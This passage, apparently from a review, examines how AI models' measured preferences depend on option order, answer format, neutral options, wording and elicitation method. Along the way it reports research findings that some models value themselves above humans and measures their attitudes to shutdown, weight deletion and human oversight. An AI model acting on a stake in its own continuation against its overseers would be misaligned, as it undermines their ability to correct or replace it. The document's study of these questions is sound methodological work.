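The letters explain only part of the result. *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (Alonso, 2026), a self-published audit, had 42 models choose between two unlabelled words. They picked the first word 67.5% of the time when the order was balanced.

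More recent models differ widely in how strongly position affects them. In *PerSo* (2026), a test in which models choose between two persuaders, 12 of 15 models picked the first option 45% to 58% of the time. The other three, Google's Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek-V3, picked the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time. The bias can also change with the material and between runs. In the data that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-examines, GPT-3.5 chose the first of two film summaries 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

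Averaging over many models can hide position biases in individual models. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas and found negligible position effects. But it pooled the models' answers, so one model's bias towards early options could have cancelled out another's bias towards late ones.

Some of this bias may come from post-training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) shows that reward models, which predict raters' judgments during training, also favour answers in certain positions. Post-training can't be the only source, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the bias towards A was about as strong in base models as in instruction-tuned ones.

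Researchers usually correct for bias from the order of the options by averaging over the orders. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that this is the only workable method for hosted models that return only text, because the bias remains even when the model is told that the order is random or asked to reason first. Researchers who can read the token probabilities can also use PriDe, a method described in *Bits or permutations?* (2026). PriDe reorders the options on a small number of questions to estimate how likely the model is to choose each label regardless of content, then removes that tendency from the model's later answers.

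### Does "always pick A" mean indifference?

In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking A (or always picking B) is a way models have learned to express indifference when the question requires a choice. They therefore argue that position effects don't show a lack of meaningful preferences.

The clearest example is a choice between $3,000 and a car. GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Position determined its answer only at the intermediate amount, where the two options may have been about equally attractive. In a random sample of pairs for which the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o often leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B.

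They also tested whether pooling the two orders made a model's choices easier to predict. Pooling turns a pair where the model always answers "A" into a 50–50 tie. They fitted their statistical scale to some of the choices and used it to predict the held-out ones. Across many models, the predictions were markedly more accurate when they pooled both orders.

The better fit is a good reason to treat such pairs as near-ties when building a scale. It is weaker evidence that models use the letter to express indifference, because pooling would improve the fit whatever caused the position effect, as long as the cause was unrelated to the content of the options.

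A constant pull towards A, like the one in the table, could also produce the result with the car. When one option is much better, the model picks it in both orders despite the pull. When the options are close, the pull determines the answer. The two explanations differ on weak preferences, because a constant pull can hide them. With the doubled pull in the earlier example, the model picks A more than 90% of the time in both orders, which looks like indifference, but without the pull it would choose x in two runs out of three.

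Other studies confirm that position matters most in close cases. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found position bias concentrated on choices between options of similar utility. *Bits or permutations?* describes work on 41 model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks. In that work, a larger share of answers changed with the option order when the model was more uncertain, and the direction of the bias followed the model's general tendency to produce a particular label. A constant pull toward one position or label would produce these results, so a learned strategy isn't needed to explain them, although they don't rule one out.

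### What averaging hides

A model that always answers A and a model that answers at random both choose each option 50% of the time once replies from the two option orders are pooled. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this happens with current models. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, written so that no rule settled the answer, and collected 40 one-letter replies from each model to each dilemma, 20 in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so each option got 50% of the pooled replies. Claude Fable 5 switched letters when the options switched places, and chose the same option 93% of the time.

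The index of how firmly a model chooses is the distance of each pooled share from 50%, doubled and then averaged over the dilemmas. It is 0 if every dilemma splits evenly and 1 if every choice is unanimous, so a low score normally suggests that a model has no firm values. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, but it gave the same majority letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, so we can learn almost nothing about its values from the score. Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and gave the same majority letter in both orders on 11 of the 18.

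Some matches occur by chance. If a model chose between the two options at random with equal probability, 20 runs would produce a majority about 82% of the time (the rest would be ties), so both orders would have a majority about 68% of the time. Those majorities would agree half the time, giving matches in about 34% of dilemmas, or six out of 18. Opus's 11 matches would be unlikely by chance, but Claude Sonnet 5's nine could be.

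Won and colleagues had collected these answers from the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers. When they sent the same dilemmas to Opus through the API, the share of dilemmas with matching letters fell from 61% to 39%, and it fell further to 22% with reasoning enabled. The index rose from 0.34 to 0.66 through the API and was 0.64 with reasoning enabled. DeepSeek's index was 0.63 with reasoning enabled.

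This is some evidence against the indifference hypothesis. If Opus had answered B because it was consistently indifferent, its choices should have stayed near 50% under the other setups. The evidence isn't decisive, because a different setup might create a preference rather than uncover one, and Won and colleagues don't claim that any of their readings is the true one. Reasoning was off in both the command-line program and the first API test, so it can't explain the rise in Opus's index.

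A researcher should report the counts for each order next to the pooled share. A pooled share of 50% could come from a model that follows a position rule and answers A 20 times out of 20 in both orders, or from one that answers A 10 times out of 20 in both, as a coin would.

### Replying with a letter, a number or a sentence

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured how models' answers are affected by two format changes that keep a question's meaning the same. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with four-point answer scales, such as how important religion is in one's life. One change reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". The other asked for the full text of the answer instead of its number.

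They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with real differences between people. The standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data was 0.114, about a third of one step on a four-point scale. The format changes often moved the models' answers by more than that. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model's values are closer to one country's than another's only because of the direction of the scale.

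These shifts were measured at temperature 0, which probably exaggerates them, because a tiny change in the prompt can then move a nearly tied answer a full step. The problem still matters, because many published surveys of models also use temperature 0. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found an even larger average shift, about 0.20, after reversing the scales for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and notes that order effects in human surveys are generally modest.

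Letting a model answer in words can make its choices more stable. *Bits or permutations?* cites a comparison of written answers with first-token probabilities. Where the two disagreed, the written answers were more stable when the options changed order. But switching to free text can also change the answers themselves. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared free-text and multiple-choice answers to questions about preferences that the given information left open. The format made a significant difference in about half of the comparisons, including 10 of 20 for GPT-5.2 and 11 of 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the task.

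Requiring a bare letter also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, which complicates studies of bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* had ten open models choose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical options in both orders. On one set of questions about gender, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b favoured one side by 65 percentage points when it reasoned first and by less than one point when it answered directly. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies bias. Won and colleagues' results suggest that the model may instead have tended to choose the same letter when it answered directly, which would look neutral once the two orders were averaged. The pooled gap alone can't show which explanation is correct.

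Opus 4.8 refused about one in ten of Won and colleagues' requests through the API, in some cases because a single-letter answer would misrepresent a judgment that depended on the situation.

### Adding a neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues reported, based on forced choices, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral option contributed to this result. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving one person from one country and one person from another, for every pair of the same 11 countries and in both orders. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the average ratings produced a ranking of countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair, giving each country a score of exactly 0.50.

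The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the format, but it doesn't directly refute the original figures. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings that compared one life with one other life. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices and derived exchange rates, which estimate how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. An average rating can't be converted into an exchange rate. The experiment also tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

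Newer studies of other questions found that models choose neutral answers at widely varying rates. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option. On BBQ, a set of questions whose context gives no basis for choosing either person, the ten models took that option in 80% to almost 100% of their answers about gender. On StereoSet, which pairs stereotypical statements with anti-stereotypical ones, none took it more than 20% of the time. *Mind the Gap* offered two neutral answers, and when asked for their stated preferences, models gave a neutral answer 48% to 100% of the time.

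According to *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, adding a neutral option rarely changed the skew of the remaining choices by more than five percentage points. Its figures for gender support this on StereoSet, where the skew changed that much for only one model. Across all five question sets, however, the skew changed by at least five points in 23 of 50 cases, and on BBQ it shrank by at least that much for nine of the ten models. A lean in forced answers can therefore persist or mostly disappear when the model is free to abstain, and the forced answers alone don't show which will happen.

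The position of the neutral option can also affect the answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the three options of a social-bias test, one of which let the model abstain. The overall abstention rate hardly changed, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between answering and abstaining because of the order alone. A study that always puts "no preference" last can therefore be wrong about particular questions even if it is accurate on average.

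Models also underuse neutral options. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* includes selection problems with a "none of the above" option. No model chose it when a valid answer existed. When there was no valid answer, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 3% of the time. A low rate of neutral answers is therefore poor evidence that a model has a preference.

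### Is the neutral answer truer?

GPT-4o's neutral answers about countries may come more from training than from any value it places on lives. Developers have a reason to make an assistant treat nationalities equally, and raters would probably mark down a reply that ranked them. The model could have learned to say "no preference" whenever a question compares groups of people, but it might still favour one group when a task doesn't allow that answer.

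But training also produced the ranking on the four-point scale, so we can't tell which answer is truer from where it came from. A model may also be indifferent between two options even if it consistently picks one when forced to choose. Similarly, a person who values two charities equally might name the same one every time, perhaps because its name comes to mind first.

Offering unequal numbers of lives would be a better test than offering one for one. A researcher could offer one life in country X against two in country Y, then two in X against one in Y, with "no preference" available both times. If the model chose the two lives both times, its neutral answer to the one-for-one question would suggest that it values the lives equally, or at least that any difference is too small to outweigh a second life. If it still answered "no preference", it would be declining to compare the countries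 at all. If it chose the two lives only when they were in X, it would be ranking lives in X above lives in Y, despite its neutral answer to the one-for-one question.

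## How much does the result change with the wording or the method of asking?

After settling the order and labels of the options, a researcher can still word the question in different ways, or replace it with an indirect method, such as offering the model points to see what downsides it will accept in exchange. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a rule for telling these two kinds of change apart. Prompts count as variants of one measurement if they have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. Changing any of these creates a different instrument, meaning a complete way of eliciting a preference.

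### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested their forced-choice results against five superficial changes. They translated the material into six other languages, introduced typing errors and odd punctuation, and reworded the question, for example to "Which of these choices would you select?" They also replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue, and placed the question after a long software-engineering task. They refitted the scale for each version and correlated the outcomes' average scores between versions. The correlations were high throughout for both models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and well above those for randomly generated scores.

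Random scores are an easy baseline to beat, though. The study's outcomes include an asteroid devastating the Earth and the gift of a kayak, and a model should rank those two in the same order under any wording it can follow. With outcomes that far apart, the correlation can be high even if the model's choices in close comparisons change every time.

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, tested how wording affects choices where neither option is obviously better. They started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it to get 50 versions. They then gave five models 200 pairs of first names, in both orders and with every wording, and did the same with pairs of numbers and invented cities.

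Wording accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variance in the results, depending on the model and the material. In 12 of the 14 combinations analysed, results differed between wordings by more than chance would explain. Even a few percent can matter, because most of the variance was noise, which more runs would average out. Wording sometimes matters more than the options themselves. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between numbers, wording accounted for 10% of the variance and the particular pair of numbers for 4%. By contrast, when Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between names, wording accounted for 7% and the pair for 42%.

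Some effects of wording are easy to explain. One of the 50 versions asks which name the model would "put first", and with that wording Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly picked the name that came first in the alphabet. In an earlier round of the experiment, which used numbers, only 0.2% of choices made with the same wording conflicted with a single ranking, compared with a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" The "put first" wording probably turned the question into a sorting task, so the more consistent answers are not evidence of a firmer preference. Blumer and colleagues could see no clear reason why "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also gave unusual results.

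Some preferences remained despite the rewording. Averaged over all 50 versions, every model favoured names that were more popular for babies born in 2020, choosing them in 62% to 75% of pairs if we also count popularity in 2000. But a researcher who used only one version could have badly misjudged the strength of such a preference and, for some features of the items, even its direction.

Spreading the same number of runs over several wordings gives a more accurate estimate than repeating one wording. Suppose an answer's average share across all reasonable wordings is 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between wordings. With 200 runs of one wording, the sampling error is about 3.5 points and the choice of wording contributes 10, for a total error of √(3.5² + 10²), or about 10.6 points. With 20 runs of each of ten wordings, the total error is √(3.5² + 10²/10), or about 4.7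 points.

Sensitivity to wording also depends on the task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five language models each rewrite the prompts for four tasks. On a questionnaire asking models to describe their own values, the standard deviation between versions was 9.3% of the average score. On the other three tasks, which involved decisions guided by values, it was between 1.7% and 2.5%. The scores are on different scales, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that self-description is more sensitive to wording.

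*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested models trained on collections of opinions, using the original prompt template and four alternatives. The training's effect on values was visible with all five templates, but the measured level of agreement depended somewhat on the template. A model may also be sensitive to rewording on any subject, not just values. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tests for this by comparing questions about beliefs with multiple-choice questions that have correct answers, which is a sensible control for preference studies too.

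### Choosing between lives or between pieces of news

Rewording can also expose a disagreement about what the original question meant. Mazeika and colleagues' prompt presents its two options as observations about the state of the world. In the experiment they used to derive exchange rates between lives in different countries, each option was the observation that a certain number of people from one country had been saved from terminal illness.

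The critic who reported unstable answers from GPT-4o-mini also objected that this question has the model choose which of two pieces of news would be better to hear, rather than whom to save. News carries other information. For example, news that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria is plainly good. The same news about someone in the United States is more ambiguous, because malaria is rare there and a case might point to an outbreak. A model could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing a Nigerian life more.

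To test this, the critic rewrote the options so that each also stated what happened to the other group. For example, one option had originally stated only that 600 Christians were saved. The critic added that 500 Muslims died, and changed the other option to state that 500 Muslims were saved and 600 Christians died. The table shows GPT-4o's exchange rates for three countries, with the value of a life in Japan set to 1.

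| Country | Original question | Both groups' fates stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |

One life in Nigeria was worth nearly 12 in the United States with the original question and about two with the new one. The gap between religions also shrank, from 5.9 Christian lives for each atheist life to 1.4.

The order of the countries didn't change, and the logarithms of the rates in the table's two columns correlate at more than 0.99. Three countries are too few to generalize from, but the result would have passed a robustness check based on correlations, even though the change of wording removed most of the inequality that made the original result alarming.

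The research team replied that they had deliberately designed the question this way so that the model would judge the state of the world each observation implied. They agreed that they should have been clearer about whether both things could happen. They also agreed that stating this would describe different states of the world, so they wouldn't expect identical scores. They accepted that the models have no single set of scores that holds in every setting, and said that letting a model reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

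But they didn't think the objection applied to this experiment. They argued that the phrase "who would otherwise die" made it clear that only one group would survive, and that the news would imply little else about a country because people everywhere die of terminal illness. The critic answered that the released code seemed to take the published figures from a version without that phrase, and asked why stating both groups' fates had shrunk the gaps so much if the original wording was already clear. The discussion ended without an answer to either point.

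The second point is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the smaller gaps are the true ones. The new version mentions deaths in both options, which might trigger the same trained reluctance to rank groups of people that may explain GPT-4o's neutral answers.

A single word can also change the result. Mazeika and colleagues report that some AIs value themselves above humans, based partly on choices about giving extra years of healthy life to "You". In a smaller test, the critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued these years much more when they went to "You" than when they went to "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and least when they went to an AI assistant of that description without the "You". Some of the apparent selfishness may therefore come from a model interpreting "you" as it would in a question to a person.

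### Five methods for the same outcomes

Published studies of models' preferences have reached conflicting conclusions, but they used different models, outcomes and methods, so nobody could tell which difference caused the conflict. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the method.

He chose 15 outcomes that might matter to the welfare of an AI system, including shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations, human oversight and repetitive work. Eight models faced each outcome through five instruments, five times each, which took 11,400 scored calls at temperature 1. The instruments were

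- a forced choice between two outcomes, in Mazeika and colleagues' wording
- a numerical ramp, which offers points that come with the outcome at several numbered levels of intensity, and records the level at which the model stops taking the points
- a verbal ramp, which works the same way but describes the levels in words
- a direct request for the rate at which one outcome trades against another
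- a request to predict which of two outcomes the model would choose.

Hung averaged the scores over all the models and compared how the instruments ranked the outcomes. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps at 0.86. But the forced-choice ranking was a poor guide to where the models stopped taking points, correlating at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal ramp.

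Correlations based on 15 outcomes are imprecise. If we treat the outcomes as a sample from a larger set, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.01 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. The interval includes a modest real relationship but excludes one as strong as the agreement between paraphrases.

The negative correlation needs more caution. Hung defined every score so that a higher value meant more willingness to accept the outcome, and he predicted that all the correlations would be positive. Two of the ten were negative, and both involve the verbal ramp. The published version of that ramp covered only unpleasant outcomes, so he had to write the favourable wording himself. He interpreted the negative correlations as real disagreement but couldn't exclude a sign error. An error that reversed the whole ramp seems unlikely, since correcting it would change the ramp's correlation with the numerical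 ramp from 0.86 to −0.86. An error that affected only the favourable outcomes would be harder to spot. Neither error would affect the correlation of 0.01, which doesn't involve the verbal ramp.

### How much would carry over to another method?

Hung used generalisability theory to estimate how far results from these instruments would generalise to others. Classical test theory treats the error in a score as one quantity, while generalisability theory splits the variance of the scores by source, such as the rater, the test item or the occasion. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains this approach for essay marking. A researcher can then work out whether more raters or more occasions would reduce the error most.

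The five instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to a common mean and spread. This removes overall differences between models and between instruments, leaving only each model's profile, which is how its 15 scores compare with one another. The variance of the rescaled scores has five parts.

| Source | Variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
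| Outcome | 0.1883 | A ranking common to all models and instruments |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | Changes in that ranking from one instrument to another, common to all models |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | Differences between models that hold across instruments |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | Differences between models that change with the instrument |
| Residual | 0.3279 | Differences between repeats of the same measurement |

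The differences between models have a total variance of 0.2242, of which 0.1963 (87.6%) depends on the instrument. Noisy estimates would produce some apparent dependence even if every instrument measured the same thing. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size with no instrument effect. The apparent dependence averaged 28% and reached at most 44%, so noise alone can't explain his result.

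The generalisability coefficient is the proportion of the variance in measured differences between models that comes from differences that hold across instruments. With i instruments and r repeats on each, it is

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/i + 0.3279/(i × r))

With five instruments and five repeats, the denominator is 0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131 = 0.0803, and the coefficient is 0.348. With one instrument used once, the denominator is 0.5521 and the coefficient is 0.051.

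Repeating a single instrument shrinks only the last term. Ten repeats raise the coefficient to 0.109, and unlimited repeats would raise it only to 0.0279 / 0.2242, or about 0.124. Adding instruments raises the coefficient considerably more because it shrinks both terms. Doubling the repeats in the original design would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. A study would need about 38 instruments with five repeats each to reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases.

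These low figures concern differences between models. If the five models in this analysis had nearly the same preferences, the model × outcome variance would be small however good the instruments were. The models' profiles were in fact quite similar, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95 after averaging over instruments.

The ranking the models share is more reliable, but still not very reliable. By the same reasoning, its coefficient for one instrument with unlimited models and repeats would be 0.1883 / (0.1883 + 0.3124), or about 0.38. Results differ between instruments both in what models in general prefer and in how one model differs from the next.

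### Results for single outcomes

When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the coefficient varied widely. It was 0.894 for human oversight, and also fairly high for criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746). It was 0 for four outcomes: deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations.

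A zero means that the study found no difference between the models that held across the instruments. This could happen if every model disliked the outcome equally, so a zero doesn't show that models are indifferent to it. Equal dislike doesn't fully explain the zero for weight deletion, because the models differed a great deal on individual instruments, but those differences changed from one instrument to the next.

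Some of these outcomes bear on existing policy. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of retired models and to ask each model about its retirement beforehand, and it already lets some Claude models end distressing conversations. The study suggests that one set of interview answers is weak evidence of what a particular model wants, though it gives no reason to think such measures are wrong. Each coefficient is based on variation among only five models, so the exact order of the outcomes could easily change with a different set of five.

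### Refusals and missing models

The method of asking also affected whether the models answered. When asked for an exchange rate, they gave usable answers 71.9% of the time and refused 8.6% of the time, while the verbal ramp got usable answers 92.3% of the time. A model's refusal rate under one method is therefore a poor guide to its refusal rate under another.

The share of usable answers varied even more between models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer to every scored request. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one to 63.3% of requests and refused 18.4%. Hermes, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that Nous Research trained further, gave one to only 37.1%, partly because about a third of its responses hit the token limit. Every scorable exchange rate Claude gave was exactly zero, so its exchange rates provided no ranking of outcomes to analyse.

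Hung's statistical method needs a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repeat, so he had to drop Claude, Hermes and Llama from the main analysis. The 87.6% figure and all the coefficients describe only the remaining five models, which were in effect selected for complying with nearly every request.

Gemini stayed in the analysis although 96% of its exchange rates were also zero. Rescaling stretches its few nonzero rates to the same spread as a full set of scores, which could exaggerate the disagreement between instruments. The main result doesn't depend on including Gemini, because the share that varied with the instrument stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung removed any one model or any one instrument.

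He also compared Llama with Hermes to see whether preferences come from pretraining or post-training. The two share a base model, but their profiles correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at 0.60 with DeepSeek's and 0.57 with GPT's. We would expect this if post-training determined the answers, but also if Hermes's scores were mostly noise. Hermes's highest correlation with any model was just 0.26, and it gave too few usable answers to tell which explanation is right.

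The study is a preprint by a single author, Hung, from a short research sprint in August 2026. He recorded his predictions and rules before collecting the data, but in his own repository rather than with an independent registry. All the calls went through one gateway within 102 minutes, so Hung would not have noticed an effect specific to that service or day. The raw responses are stored with the code, so the scoring is easy to check.

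### Why paraphrases can agree when methods do not

Scores can agree closely between paraphrases of a question but poorly between methods of asking it. Suppose that 10% of the variance in a set of scores comes from something every method would detect, 80% from the method and 10% from the exact wording. Scores from two paraphrases within one method would correlate at 0.9, because they share everything except the effect of wording, while scores from two different methods would correlate at 0.1, because they share only what every method detects.

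In all of Mazeika and colleagues' variants, the model chose between two described outcomes, and the scoring stayed the same. Any effect of that format on the scores would have been present in every variant, so comparing them couldn't reveal it. A similar format probably also explains the 0.99 correlation between forced choice and self-prediction in Hung's study. He counted them as separate instruments, but in both he asked for nearly the same answer in nearly the same way.

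A direct comparison of the two studies is also unfair because Hung's models are newer and his 15 outcomes cover a much narrower range than the asteroid and the kayak, which makes high correlations harder to get. He also used only one wording for each instrument, so the wording could explain some of what he attributes to the method. To measure the two effects separately, a researcher would have to test several paraphrases of every instrument on the same models and outcomes.

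The setting of a question can have a similar effect. In Mazeika and colleagues' check, the long software task hardly changed GPT-4o's scores, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports substantial shifts when the context was the job the model was doing, such as writing a news article or a video script. That study used more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five settings, and according to Hung, its exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model can ignore a software log because it has nothing to do with the question that follows, whereas the job the model is doing may change what counts as a suitable answer.

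## Do repeated choices fit together into a consistent ranking?

Suppose a model picks oak over maple in all 100 runs, whichever is listed first. Training may have amplified a small difference in reward, or the model may produce the word "oak" more readily than "maple". Neither explanation requires the model to have a general ranking of trees.

The more outcomes a model compares, the less likely its choices are to fit a single ranking by chance. Three outcomes make three pairs and eight possible sets of answers, two of which are circular (for example, x over y, y over z and z over x), so a model answering at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time. With ten outcomes and 45 pairs, random answers would fit a single ranking only about once in ten million tries. But a consistent ranking could still be based on something as trivial as alphabetical order.

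### Completeness, transitivity and the Thurstonian model

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes x and y, the model prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold, a researcher can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

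Real choices are noisy, so Mazeika and colleagues fit a version of Thurstone's model. It treats an outcome's utility as a fresh draw from a bell curve each time, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The outcome with the higher draw wins, which gives

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that receiving a kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and receiving a horse has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then 1, and the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%.

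Suppose a third option, a gift of $10, has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The model should then choose the horse over the money 73% of the time and the kayak over the money 95% of the time. A researcher can estimate the means and standard deviations from some pairs and then check the prediction for a pair left out of the fit. If the model usually chose the money over the kayak, no set of means could match all three results.

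### Few cycles among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues collected choices among their 500 outcomes from 18 open and five proprietary models. They sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices among them formed a cycle. Random choices would form one 25% of the time. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. The fitted scale also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

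However, cycles are likely mainly among outcomes that the model values about equally, and three outcomes drawn from such a varied list will rarely be that close in value. The rate of cycles among closely valued outcomes could therefore be much higher than the rate of below 1% over the whole list.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. A forced choice always produces an answer, so a gap in the ranking can't show up as a missing answer. Mazeika and colleagues instead measured decisiveness, and found that larger models split their choices less evenly. But decisiveness isn't the same as completeness, because by their definition a model that is indifferent between two outcomes still has complete preferences.

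A better way to tell indifference from a gap in the ranking is to improve one option slightly. A model that is indifferent between the kayak and the horse should prefer the kayak plus $10 to the horse. If its choices still split evenly, it may not rank the two on a common scale.

Some of their other tests provide good additional evidence because they depend on how far apart outcomes are in utility, as well as their order. For example, a lottery with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between the utility of $100 and the utility of nothing. The difference between this average and the utility implied by the models' choices shrank as models became more capable.

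Models also answered open questions in their own words, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Position effects can't explain this match, but familiarity could explain some of it, since a model might choose the most famous painting in both formats.

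The trend with capability has some independent support. Wang and colleagues had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and also found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

### Improving one option at a time

*Incoherent Values?* uses many of the same statements to test whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B. If it doesn't, its preferences form a cycle, because it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

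*Incoherent Values?* takes 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements and adds three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making ladders of seven statements. In one ladder published on the project's website, the original statement is "A human is happy for ten minutes." The weakest version describes a faint flicker of contentment, and the strongest describes happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

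They compared every rung with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder. Each pair got 20 trials, ten in each order, at a requested temperature of 0. For each model, this took about 420,000 calls and produced 3,000 curves. Each curve shows how often each of the seven rungs of one ladder beat one comparison statement. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next, and a model's strict monotonicity score is the share of its curves that pass.

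GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model, was inconsistent when choosing between human happiness and saving one alligator from death. It chose human happiness less often when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the second-highest level to the highest.

When the models chose directly between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. But averaged over 16 model setups, only 59.5% of the curves passed. The failures are therefore unlikely to come from disagreement about which rung is better.

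### The effect of reasoning

The researchers tested six models both with and without reasoning. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend under the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which uses all the individual trials and allows for small dips.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, no reasoning | Strict monotonicity, reasoning | Reliable rise, no reasoning | Reliable rise, reasoning |
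|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the strict score in five of the six models, and by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family. With reasoning, Nano scored higher than Standard did without it. The exception was GLM-4.5 Hybrid, whose score fell by about nine points.

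Model size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest. Mini scored higher than Standard in both modes, and Llama 3.1 8B, a far less capable model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this. Three versions of one model are also weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

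The comparison between the two modes is imperfect, partly because the prompt wording also changed. With reasoning, the GPT-5.4 models had a limit of only 150 or 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for Opus. If that limit cut off longer reasoning, the analysis would have dropped those replies as unreadable, and they may have been the ones about the hardest choices.

Reasoning also made a reliable upward trend less common in all six models, even though it raised their strict scores. Both can happen when a curve is flat. If a model always prefers saving the alligator, however happy the human is, the human's win rate is 0% on every rung. The curve never falls, so it passes the strict test, but it has no upward trend. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from firmer answers that don't change from rung to rung. Such answers are compatible with coherent preferences, but they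 aren't evidence of a finely graded scale.

### Too strict and too lenient

A model can fail the strict test because of sampling noise alone. *Incoherent Values?* gives an example of a passing curve, with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If those were a model's true probabilities and each trial were an independent draw, a curve measured with 20 trials per rung would have at least one dip more than half the time.

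Setting the temperature to 0 should remove most of this noise, but Parikh's results suggest that providers ignore that setting for recent Claude and GPT models. The researchers define a bootstrap measure, which resamples the counts to check whether noise could explain a dip, but they leave it out of their main results.

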